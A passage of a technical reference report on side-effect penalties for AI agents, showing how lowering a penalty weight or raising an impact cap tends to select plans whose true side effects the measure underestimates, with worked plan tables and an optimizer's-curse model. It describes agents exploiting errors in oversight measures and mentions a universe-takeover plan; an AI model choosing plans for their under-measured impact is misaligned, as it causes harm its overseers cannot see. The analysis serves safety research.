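# Relaxing a side-effect penalty selects for plans whose impact the measure underestimates

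## Side-effect penalties and lowering them until an agent is useful

Designers can make an AI agent cautious by subtracting a penalty for side effects from its reward. A common proposal is to start with a prohibitively high penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. This report examines the argument that lowering the penalty first allows the plans with the smallest measured side effects relative to their reward, and that these tend to be plans whose side effects the measure underestimates.

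A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Suppose a household robot earns reward for carrying a box across a living room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will walk through it if that saves a second. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses nearly the same example, with an office cleaning robot, to argue that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance. One remedy the paper discusses is a general penalty on changing the environment, called an impact regularizer.

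### The penalized objective

Call a complete course of action that the agent could choose a plan, and count doing nothing as one of the plans. The agent then picks the plan with the highest value of

u − λM

where the reward u is how well the plan scores on the task, the measured impact M is the number that the impact measure assigns to the plan, and the penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of measured impact costs. In reinforcement learning, where an agent collects reward step by step, it also pays the penalty step by step, and u and M are totals over the whole plan. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the same objective in other letters and added a condition: u should have an upper bound that the agent can get close to without much difficulty, while M has no bound. Otherwise a large enough gain in reward could pay for any amount of impact.

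An agent does nothing when the penalty weight λ is very high, and behaves as if there were no penalty when λ is very low. In an invented example, the robot gets a reward of 1 for the path through the vase, 0.9 for a slower path around it, and 0 for standing still. The measured impacts are 1, 0.1 and 0. At a weight of 10, the three plans are worth −9, −0.1 and 0, so the robot stands still. At a weight of 1, they are worth 0, 0.8 and 0, so it walks around the vase. Below a weight of one ninth, the extra penalty for breaking the vase is smaller than the extra reward for the faster path, so the robot breaks it.

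*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of making an omelette to explain why one would penalize impact rather than forbid it. A rule against irreversible changes would stop the agent from breaking eggs, however much anyone wanted the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette justifies breaking the eggs, but the small reward for a shortcut does not justify breaking a vase. A middle course is an impact cap, under which the agent maximizes reward among all plans whose measured impact stays below a limit.

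### Two published measures

A measure of change needs a baseline to compare the world with. The agent's starting state is a poor choice because it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Later measures mostly compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, either from the beginning or at its latest step.

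Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, tracks which states of the world the agent can still bring about. The reachability of a state x from a state s is a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if no course of action leads from s to x, and in the discounted version it shrinks with the number of steps that the agent needs. The measured impact of being in s, when inaction would have led to s′, is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the environment:

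d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the maximum keeps gains in the reachability of some states from cancelling losses in others. Once the vase breaks, every state that contains the intact vase becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized for all of them. A simpler measure, which recorded only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, gave the same maximal penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over states to fix this.

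Attainable utility preservation puts goals in the place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, supply the agent with a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some other goal it might have had, and penalize any change in how well it could pursue them. For an action a in a state s, the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

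where r is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted future reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The denominator rescales the penalty so that it does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Gains in ability cost as much as losses, and the reason is shutdown: an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would let this pass. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designers want. In gridworlds, small worlds of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time, five randomly generated reward functions sufficed for careful behaviour. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.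 With a single random auxiliary goal, their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, though not all.

### True impact, measured impact and two sources of error

Both formulas are proxies. Amodei and colleagues describe side effects as a proxy for harm to the interests of others, and remark that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats a penalty on change as a coarse approximation to an unwritten reward function that would specify how an agent should behave towards everything outside its task. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) suggests defining a negative side effect as a loss of achievable value under the designers' true reward, which the agent does not know. A measure that captured all this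 would have to contain the designers' preferences about the whole environment, and designers who could write those down would not need a separate penalty.

The true impact I of a plan is its side effects as the designers would count them if they saw everything it did. The measured impact M is the value the formula gives, and only M enters the agent's objective. Experimenters imitate the gap between I and M by keeping a second score that the agent never observes. In their gridworlds, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli deducted 2 points from this hidden score whenever the agent caused the side effect in question.

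Estimation error is error in calculating the measure, and more data or computing can reduce it. An agent using attainable utility preservation has to learn each Qᵢ by trial and error. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that performance fell when they made the auxiliary values depend on a more distant future, because those values take more experience to learn. They also proved that the learned penalty converges to the exact one in a finite environment with unlimited exploration. Relative reachability has a similar weakness. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other and adds routes as it discovers them. If it cuts off a state it has never found a route to, that state counts as unreachable both before and after, so the agent receives no penalty. The agent can also overestimate its impact, when it knows a route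 from the baseline but hasn't yet found the one from its current state. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that, outside toy worlds, an agent must calculate both the baseline and the deviation from it with its own model of the world, which is bound to be imperfect.

Specification error is a gap between the measure and true impact that exists even when the measure is calculated correctly. Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction for objectives in general, separating harm that comes from poor data from harm that would follow "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, less a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions yield mostly harmless waste such as oxygen, and others yield toxic waste. The system measures the mass correctly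 but may still choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty weight λ does not help, since a high weight shuts down the plant and a lower one risks the release of toxic waste.

Relative reachability has its own specification error, because it counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and they suggest learning weights from human feedback. An example calculated for this reference illustrates how much equal counting can distort the measured impact. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and the agent cannot mend a broken vase but can otherwise rearrange the room as it likes. In the undiscounted version of the measure, which ignores the number of steps needed to reach a state, breaking one vase makes exactly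 half of all states unreachable, so the measured impact is 0.5. Breaking k vases gives 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.75 for two vases and just under 1 for all hundred. An owner might count the loss of all the vases as a hundred times the loss of one, but the measure counts it as less than twice as large, and more data would not change that.

### Turning the dial

None of this settles how large λ should be. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli say that λ loosely expresses how far the designers suspect they have misspecified the reward, and Lindner and colleagues add that it generally also has to convert units of impact into units of reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli derive a value for one idealized setting, in which an agent has a fixed chance p, at each step, of learning the designers' true reward function. Until then, its best policy maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for lost ability,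 and the weight on that penalty is p/(1 − p), or about 0.11 when p is one in ten. But the penalty in this result averages over the correct probability distribution of possible true rewards, so designers who cannot specify that distribution still have to choose λ by trial.

Armstrong and Levinstein described the obvious way to set the penalty's weight, which is to start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it gradually until the AI takes an action that increases u. They thought this did not seem especially safe, partly because nobody knows the right weight, and so nobody knows how fast to approach it. An operator might take a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one on the next step. They illustrated this with two dials, one with a wide safe zone between inaction and danger and the other with almost none.

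Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry, which they called the central failure, was that a safe range may not exist at all. If people learn that the AI has done something, reports and discussion of that fact alone may affect economic policy or the development of AI. An AI that can predict such consequences has no low-impact way of being useful, so it either does nothing or has a large impact. For this reason, they turned to other designs, including one that applies the penalty to everything except the AI's intended output.

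The adjustable penalty weight, λ, has nevertheless stayed in use. In the gridworlds of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, the upper limit on useful weights is easy to calculate. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Because the agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, the rescaled penalty for that step is 1 and the agent nets 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, it never finishes the task. If λ is well below 1, side effects reappear in the environment where a crate can get stuck in a corner. Weights in between worked, and the paper concludes that one can "seemingly" decrease λ until the agent becomes effective, with less risk of deploying one that is too bold. This is fair evidence for small worlds in which the experimenters already know which outcome is bad.

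Lindner and colleagues report that practitioners often tune λ this way, but judge the method insufficient in general because lowering λ by a fixed step might always take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may foresee long-term effects of its plan that the operator does not, so the operator may not notice that λ has left the safe range. They consider the problem open even when the penalty function is correct.

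These objections to lowering the penalty weight would hold even if M equaled I for every plan. The argument examined here depends on errors in M, and it applies where the objections above do not, when the operator can lower the penalty weight in arbitrarily small steps and a useful, harmless plan exists. Even then, errors in M can change which plan becomes worthwhile first. The closest example in earlier work is the chemical plant, where the system may choose the poisonous reaction because its waste weighs little. That example includes no estimate of how often lowering the penalty weight should lead to such a choice, or of how large the underestimate should be.

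Estimates of that sort come from a different literature in statistics and decision analysis, on selection among noisy estimates. Its best-known result is the optimizer's curse: the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. Research on impact penalties has made little use of this literature. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses side-effect penalties alongside models of over-optimization, a related subject, but compares the baselines that each uses. Combining the two literatures takes some arithmetic that is in neither, and calculations made for this reference are labelled as such.

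## Which plan a falling penalty makes optimal first

Doing nothing earns no reward and has no measured impact, so a plan with reward u and measured impact M beats it when u − λM is above zero, or when the penalty weight λ is below u/M. If an operator lowers λ slowly from a very high value, the agent therefore first adopts the plan with the highest ratio of reward to measured impact. For the household robot, that ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the path around the vase and 1/1 = 1 for the path through it, so the robot starts walking around the vase when λ drops below 9.

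The same ratio, there 1/1, explains the upper limit of 1 on useful weights in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues.

True impact does not appear in the ratio, but one can bring it in by writing

u/M = (u/I) × (I/M)

Here u/I is the reward per unit of true impact, which designers would use to rank the plans if they could see every side effect. I/M is the factor by which the measure underestimates a plan's impact. A plan can come first because it achieves a lot with few side effects or because the measure misses most of its side effects, and the agent's objective doesn't distinguish the two cases. The measure's errors change the order only when it underestimates some plans more than others. If it underestimated every plan tenfold, every plan's u/M would be ten times as high, and the operator would see the same plans in the same order at higher penalty weights.

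### Later switches

Call the highest penalty weight at which a plan becomes the agent's best choice the plan's unlocking weight. For the first plan this is u/M. After that, a new plan has to beat the one the agent is already following. Suppose the agent follows plan a, and plan b has a higher reward and a higher measured impact. Plan b is better when u_b − λM_b is greater than u_a − λM_a, which means

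λ < (u_b − u_a) / (M_b − M_a)

So the agent switches when λ falls below the ratio of extra reward to extra measured impact.

The fullest treatment of these switches is *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a post by Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*. The post divides measured impact by a number R instead of multiplying it by λ, so R is 1/λ, and raising R lowers the penalty weight. Written with R, the inequality above is the post's "scaled domination criterion".

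TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs, where dollars stand for reward, hours stand for impact, and λ is the value of an hour of one's time. Mowing a lawn pays $20 and tending a garden pays $15, each for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. Someone who values an hour at more than $20 is better off staying home, and below $20 mowing is worthwhile. The newspaper route averages $11.25 an hour, but someone who values an hour at that amount gains $8.75 by mowing and nothing by delivering papers. The route pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours, so it becomes the better job only when an hour is worth less than $8.33. Gardening is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time.

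The newspaper route also illustrates a theorem that TurnTrout calls "deals get worse over time". Its $11.25 an hour averages $20 for the first hour, which mowing would also have earned, and $8.33 for each of the other three. Once the agent has taken the part of a deal that pays above the average, the rest must pay below it. Each switch therefore happens at a lower ratio of reward to measured impact than the one before, and the first plan the agent adopts has the highest ratio.

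After the first switch, the ratio u/M no longer determines which plan the agent adopts next. Suppose an agent follows a plan with a reward of 0.2 and a measured impact of 1, and has two alternatives, one with a reward of 0.5 and a measured impact of 3, the other with a reward of 0.9 and a measured impact of 5.5. The smaller plan has a slightly higher u/M, 0.167 against 0.164. But the next switch depends on the extra reward per unit of extra impact over the current plan, which is 0.7/4.5, or 0.156, for the larger plan and 0.3/2, or 0.15, for the smaller one. As the penalty falls, the agent therefore adopts the larger plan first and never adopts the smaller one.

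TurnTrout also proves that each plan is optimal over at most one unbroken range of λ, so an agent never returns to a plan it has left as λ falls. When λ is low enough, the agent follows the plan with the highest reward, whatever its impact. When λ is high enough, it follows the plan with the highest reward among those with the lowest measured impact. That plan is usually to do nothing, but if the measure assigns zero impact to a plan that earns any reward, the agent will choose that plan over doing nothing at every value of λ.

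In principle, an operator could work out the whole sequence beforehand by discarding the plans that are never worthwhile and then repeatedly finding the next switch. TurnTrout gives an algorithm for this whose running time grows with the square of the number of plans, but notes that this number is usually huge.

### Plans that no weight selects

A plan's value u − λM, plotted against λ, is a straight line that starts at u and falls more steeply the larger M is. At each λ, the agent follows the plan whose line is highest. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the same picture for agents with several objectives and calls the highest lines together the upper surface. As λ falls, the agent moves along this surface from plans with little measured impact, whose lines are flatter, to plans with more, whose lines are steeper.

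Some plans are not optimal at any penalty weight. Gardening is one, since mowing beats it at every weight. But a plan can also fail to be optimal when no single alternative beats it at every weight. The survey's example is a mining company with three possible sites, two of which each yield a single mineral while the third yields some of both. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, but if it is a little poorer overall, one of the specialized sites will be worth more at any fixed pair of mineral prices. Researchers in optimization call such an option unsupported, and *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, notes that a weighted sum can miss these options when the choices are discrete. *DARC* (2026) proves that, for a finite set of candidates, every supported option is selected by some penalty weight.

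An agent skips plans in this way when returns are increasing, so that each further unit of measured impact brings more reward than the last. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which this removes every moderate option. Translated into rewards and impacts, the agent chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, earns a reward of 1 − cos x, and has a measured impact of sin x. The ratio of reward to impact is tan(x/2), which rises with x to a maximum of 1 at 90 degrees. The agent therefore does nothing while the penalty weight is above 1 and chooses the most extreme plan once the weight falls below 1, although there is a plan at every angle in between.

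Naiff and Goel say that lowering the penalty's weight from a very high value assumes a smooth transition from safe and ineffective behaviour to harmful and effective behaviour. The transition can be abrupt even if the range of available plans is smooth.

### Four plans with one bad measurement

These theorems hold for any impact values M, even inaccurate ones. If M is wrong, the agent still adopts plans in the order that follows from M. TurnTrout uses the theorems to show when a safe range of penalty weights exists, assuming that the measure assigns high impact to catastrophic plans.

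The following example, calculated for this report, has four plans (A, B, C and D) besides doing nothing. The measure gives the correct impact for A, B and D, but only a tenth of the actual impact for C.

| Plan | Reward u | Measured impact M | True impact I | u/M | u/I | Weights at which the agent follows it | The same, if the penalty used true impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 0.2 to 0.133 |
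| B | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | none | 0.133 to 0.0115 |
| C | 0.7 | 2 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.35 to 0.007 | none |
| D | 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | below 0.007 | below 0.0115 |

Plan C has the highest ratio of reward to measured impact, so the agent adopts it first, when the weight falls to 0.35. As the weight falls further, the agent never switches to A or B. B offers less reward than C for more measured impact. A has less measured impact than C, but that advantage matters less as the weight falls. Only D offers more reward than C, 0.2 more for 28 more units of measured impact, so the agent switches to D at a weight of 0.2/28, or about 0.007.

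If the penalty used true impact, the agent would adopt A when the penalty weight fell to 0.2, then switch to B at 0.4/3 (about 0.133) and to D at 0.3/26 (about 0.0115). It would never choose C, which beats B only at weights below about 0.006, where D is already better than both.

Suppose the operator needs a reward of at least 0.5 and lowers λ until the agent's plan provides it. That plan is called the first useful plan. If the measure were correct, the operator would find A's reward too low and stop at B, which has a true impact of 4. With the faulty measure, the operator stops at C instead, which gives slightly more reward than B but has a true impact of 20, five times as large.

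The operator cannot fix this by raising the weight again, because above 0.35 the agent goes back to idling. Below 0.007 it chooses D, and no weight makes it choose B. At a weight of 0.1, which would be a good choice if the measure were correct, the agent values B at 0.2 and C at 0.5. If the penalty counted all of C's side effects, the agent would value C at −1.3.

Naiff and Goel borrow from the economics of risk and return to suggest that an agent plausibly shouldn't take actions off the efficient frontier of impact and value. That rule wouldn't help here, because an agent can only compute the frontier from measured impact, which puts C on the frontier and leaves B as the only plan off it.

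### Smaller steps

Lowering λ more slowly keeps an operator from jumping over the safe range in a single step, which Armstrong and Levinstein worried might happen. In the example with a correct measure, an operator who divided λ by twenty each time could go from 0.15, where the agent follows A, to 0.0075, where it follows D, without ever seeing B. This is a different problem from the measure underestimating a plan's impact.

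Ramirez and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried twenty penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average close to 70%. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, with 54% at a weight of 1, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The researchers add that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight.

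With the faulty measure, there is no range of weights where B is optimal, so taking smaller steps does not help the operator find it. The rewards and measured impacts fix the order in which plans become optimal, and the step size determines only which of those plans the operator sees. An operator who starts at a weight of 1 and keeps halving it gets C at 0.25. TurnTrout recommends a far more careful procedure, which starts R at the measured impact of making one paperclip and raises it by that amount each time. If that impact is 0.001, the weight starts at 1,000, and the agent does nothing for 2,857 settings before adopting C at the 2,858th. The operator can miss C only by lowering the weight from above 0.35 to below 0.007 in one step, which leads to D, a worse plan.

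### Raising an impact cap instead

An operator could replace the penalty weight with a cap on impact, which Amodei and colleagues call a limited "budget" of impact. The operator could start the cap at zero and raise it gradually until the agent does something useful. As the cap rises, the agent switches plans whenever one with more reward fits under it. The first useful plan it adopts is the one with the lowest measured impact, and reward matters only in determining which plans are useful.

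In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, Everett (1963) showed that any option that is best under a penalty is also best under a cap set at that option's own level of the penalized quantity. If another plan with no more measured impact had a higher reward, it would also have a higher reward minus penalty, so the agent would have chosen it. The converse is not always true. In *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) point out that for many practical problems no penalty weight reproduces a given cap.

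TurnTrout proves the equivalent result for plans. Every plan that becomes optimal as the penalty falls also becomes optimal, in the same order, as the cap rises, but some plans become optimal only under the cap. Plan A is one of them. On the measured values, A becomes optimal when the cap reaches 1, C at 2 and D at 30. In the angle example, the operator can use a cap to hold the agent at any angle.

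Researchers disagree about whether a penalty or a cap is safer. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson imagines a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, presumably one that involves taking over the universe. An agent would choose this plan under a penalty of any weight an operator was likely to try, but a cap would exclude it. TurnTrout replies that reward in the post lies between 0 and 1, which rules such plans out, and prefers the penalty because it tends to put catastrophes later in the sequence.

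Ramirez and colleagues favour caps for strict requirements, partly because a cap sets a level that other people can check, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold, and measured impact is such a proxy. An operator who keeps raising the cap until the agent is useful also loses much of the benefit of a stated limit.

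TurnTrout prefers the penalty because of the result about order: if no catastrophe comes before a given plan under the cap, none comes before it under the penalty either. But this result applies only to plans that appear under both methods, and the penalty may skip the plan the operator wanted. Suppose the measured impact of C were 4.5 instead of 2. A rising cap would then produce A, B, C and D in turn, and the operator would stop at B. Under the penalty, the agent would adopt A at 0.2. Compared with A, B offers 0.4 more reward for 3 more units of measured impact, a ratio of 0.133, while C offers 0.5 more for 3.5, a ratio of 0.143. Because C's ratio is higher, the agent would go from A to C, skipping B, and the operator would stop there.

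In this example, the penalty leads to C if C's measured impact is below 4.75, while the cap leads to C only if it is 4 or below. The measure therefore has to underestimate C's impact by a factor of a little over four under the penalty, and by at least five under the cap. The difference is small and arises because C's higher reward offsets part of its measured impact under the penalty but not under the cap.

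The opposite problem can occur with a low-reward plan. If we add a fifth plan with a reward of 0.5, a measured impact of 1.5 and a true impact of 50, its ratio of 0.333 is just below C's. A falling penalty therefore still leads to C, but a rising cap now leads to the new plan, which has much larger side effects.

Such disagreements are limited when the agent goes straight from doing nothing to a useful plan. If every useful plan has a reward between 0.5 and 1, no useful plan has more than twice the reward of another. The two methods can then choose different plans only if their measured impacts are within a factor of two of each other. When measured impacts differ by more than that, both methods choose the plan with the lowest measured impact.

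The methods also become more alike if the agent may choose between plans at random and the cap applies to expected measured impact. Brooks and Geoffrion note that allowing random mixtures turns a problem with separate options into a linear one. In the four-plan example with a cap of 1, an agent that tossed a coin between C and doing nothing would have an expected measured impact of 1 and an expected reward of 0.35, compared with 0.2 from A. The agent then never chooses A under the cap either, and it starts using C as soon as the cap is above zero.

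The chance that an agent's options include a plan like C depends on how the measure's errors vary from plan to plan.

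## How random measurement error becomes underestimation in the chosen plan

In the four-plan example, the agent adopted plan C first because the measure missed nine tenths of C's impact. A milder version of this can happen even when a measure is right on average. If it is too high for some plans and too low for others, the plans with the lowest measured impact will mostly be ones it underestimates.

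### Choosing the highest estimate

Decision analysts know this problem from estimates of value. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the top estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

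In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment from choosing that option. The expected disappointment grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these examples and gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is really best, and a true value no higher. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as great for the chosen option as for the best one, for which it averages zero. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

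Three equal options are an extreme case, because only error makes their estimates differ. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.21 when Δ is 2. The original table had 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. When Δ is 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but still overestimates the chosen option's value by a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

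The winner's curse in auctions is a version of the same problem: the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other auctions in the review, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted. This fits the idea that the curse grows with the number of estimates, though real bidders may also be overconfident.

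### Choosing the lowest cost

Lower impact is better, so the measure tends to underestimate the impact of the plan that looks best. Suppose three plans each have a true impact of 10, and the measure's errors are unbiased with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the three measured impacts averages 10 − 0.85 × 2, or 8.3. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the lowest estimate, on average, can't be higher than the lowest of the plans' average estimates. Contractors face the same problem when the lowest bid wins a job, since the winner has probably underestimated what the work will cost.

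The closest parallel to a falling penalty comes from transport planning. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, examined whether road and rail projects could run over budget on average without anyone having lied about the costs. They took 461 projects proposed for Sweden's national transport plan, treated the official costs and benefits as true, and added random errors to both. They then selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefit to cost. An agent under a falling penalty chooses its first plan in the same way, by the highest ratio of reward to measured impact.

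The estimates were unbiased for the whole list but not for the selected projects. The selected projects ran over their estimated costs by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and by about 30% when it was 0.5. When Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times and selected only the best tenth, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average underestimate of costs rose to almost 40%.

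They prove that a stricter cutoff always makes this bias larger. A plan is chosen only if u/M exceeds λ, so a high λ is a strict cutoff. An operator who starts with a prohibitive penalty and lowers it until the first useful plan appears therefore applies the strictest cutoff that any useful plan can pass. This is cautious if the measure is correct, but it also gives the measure's errors the most influence over which plan comes first. At a very low λ, the errors would have almost no influence, but the agent would hardly avoid side effects at all.

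Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that selected projects are still better on average than random ones, so they don't conclude that planners should ignore cost estimates. In their simulations, the selected projects had a much higher ratio of benefit to cost even when the errors were large. The same is true of plans selected under an impact penalty, within limits described below.

### Goodhart's curse and the advantage of noisy estimates

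Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He calls the result Goodhart's curse. An agent that optimizes a proxy for what people value will tend to choose plans that the proxy rates too highly, even though it isn't seeking out the proxy's errors. The optimizer's curse thus extends from errors in estimating a measure to errors in the measure itself, since an agent that calculates a flawed measure perfectly will still select for its flaws.

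Yudkowsky also points out that selection favours options with noisy estimates. In his example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and another five each lose $20, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about 90% of the time, by a calculation made for this reference. The estimates for the good actions are unlikely to exceed about $14, while the highest of the five estimates for the losing actions averages $96.

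Side-effect estimates are likely to be noisiest for plans unlike anything the designers tested. A household robot's designers may have checked the measure carefully on routes across a living room, but not at all on plans that involve the fuse box. To estimate how much this matters using the model in the next part, suppose an agent has 900 familiar plans and 100 unfamiliar ones, equally good on average, and the measure's typical error is a factor of 1.6 for familiar plans and 2.7 for unfamiliar ones. If the plans otherwise differ only moderately, the first plan the agent adopts is unfamiliar about two times in three. If half of the plans are unfamiliar, this rises to about 98%.

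### A model of the first useful plan

The following model, made for this reference, gives the size of the underestimate. It describes errors as factors, because an impact measure is more likely to be wrong by a factor of two than by a fixed number of units. Define the log error of a plan as

ε = ln(M/I)

The log error is zero when the measure is correct and negative when the measure underestimates the plan's impact. A log error of −0.69 means the measured impact is half the true impact, and −2.3 means a tenth.

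Suppose the agent has n useful plans, and that across these plans ln u, ln I and ε are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_u, σ_I and σ_ε. The log errors average zero. Assume too that the agent goes straight from doing nothing to a useful plan, so that the first useful plan is the one with the highest u/M, or equivalently the highest value of

S = ln u − ln I − ε

The variance of S is the sum of the other three, σ_S² = σ_u² + σ_I² + σ_ε². When a plan's S is above average, the excess comes partly from a high reward, partly from a low true impact and partly from an underestimate. With normal distributions, each of these accounts on average for its share of the variance, so the error's part is σ_ε²/σ_S². The highest S among n plans is on average σ_S·m_n above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Multiplying the two gives the expected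 log error of the first useful plan:

−(σ_ε²/σ_S)·m_n

For ten plans, m_n is 1.54, as in Smith and Winkler's example with ten equal options. It is 2.51 for a hundred plans, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for up to a hundred million plans.

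"Random" here means only that the errors vary across plans in a way unrelated to reward and true impact. The model would still apply if an agent calculated the same wrong M for a plan every time, because it describes how the error differs between plans.

Suppose there are a thousand plans and σ_u is 0.5, so about two thirds of the rewards are within a factor of 1.6 of the typical one. In the accurate case, true impacts vary more than the errors do (σ_I = 1, σ_ε = 0.5). In the noisy case, the errors vary more (σ_I = 0.5, σ_ε = 1), and a third of the plans have a measured impact wrong by more than a factor of 2.7.

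| First useful plan out of 1,000 | Accurate case | Noisy case |
|---|---|---|
| u/M compared with a typical plan | 53 times higher | 53 times higher |
| Part due to higher reward | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Part due to lower true impact | 14 times | 1.9 times |
| Part due to underestimated impact | 1.9 times | 14 times |

The three parts multiply to 53. The true impact of the first useful plan is typically about 1.9 times its measured impact in the accurate case and about 14 times in the noisy case. These factors are converted from the expected log error, and individual cases vary. There is about an 8% chance that the measure doesn't underestimate the first useful plan in the accurate case, and almost no chance of this in the noisy case.

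An operator who sees only rewards and measured impacts can't tell the two cases apart, because measured impacts vary equally widely in both. Suppose a typical useful plan has a true impact of 100 and the operator would accept an impact of up to 10. In both cases, the first useful plan will have a measured impact of about 3.7, well below the operator's limit. Its true impact will be about 7 in the accurate case and 52 in the noisy one.

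Under a rising impact cap, the factors are slightly larger, about 2.1 and 18, because differences in reward among useful plans don't matter there. σ_u drops out of the formula, and the error accounts for a larger share of what remains. If every reward lies between 0.5 and 1, σ_u is at most 0.35, so a value of 0.5 overstates how much reward dilutes the errors under a penalty.

There is some evidence that formulas of this kind work in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. They used the same normal model to predict what share of the best candidate's lead over the other candidates was real, and checked the prediction on held-out questions. Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted share differed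 from the observed share by 0.064 on average. On 16-question tests, 1% to 51% of the lead was real, depending on the setting.

Most of the inflation that Hu and Tang found goes away with more data. In their preregistered runs, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on a reused 16-question test than on the held-out questions, but only 1 to 5 points higher when the reused test had 256 questions. More data improves an impact measure only to the extent that its errors are estimation errors. Nobody has reported σ_ε and σ_I for real impact measures, so the two cases above are illustrations, not forecasts.

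### How close the first useful plan comes to the worst-measured one

It would be easy to conclude that a falling penalty finds the plan with the largest underestimate of all. In the model, it generally doesn't. The worst-measured of n plans has an expected log error of −σ_ε·m_n, and dividing the first useful plan's expected log error by this gives

σ_ε/σ_S

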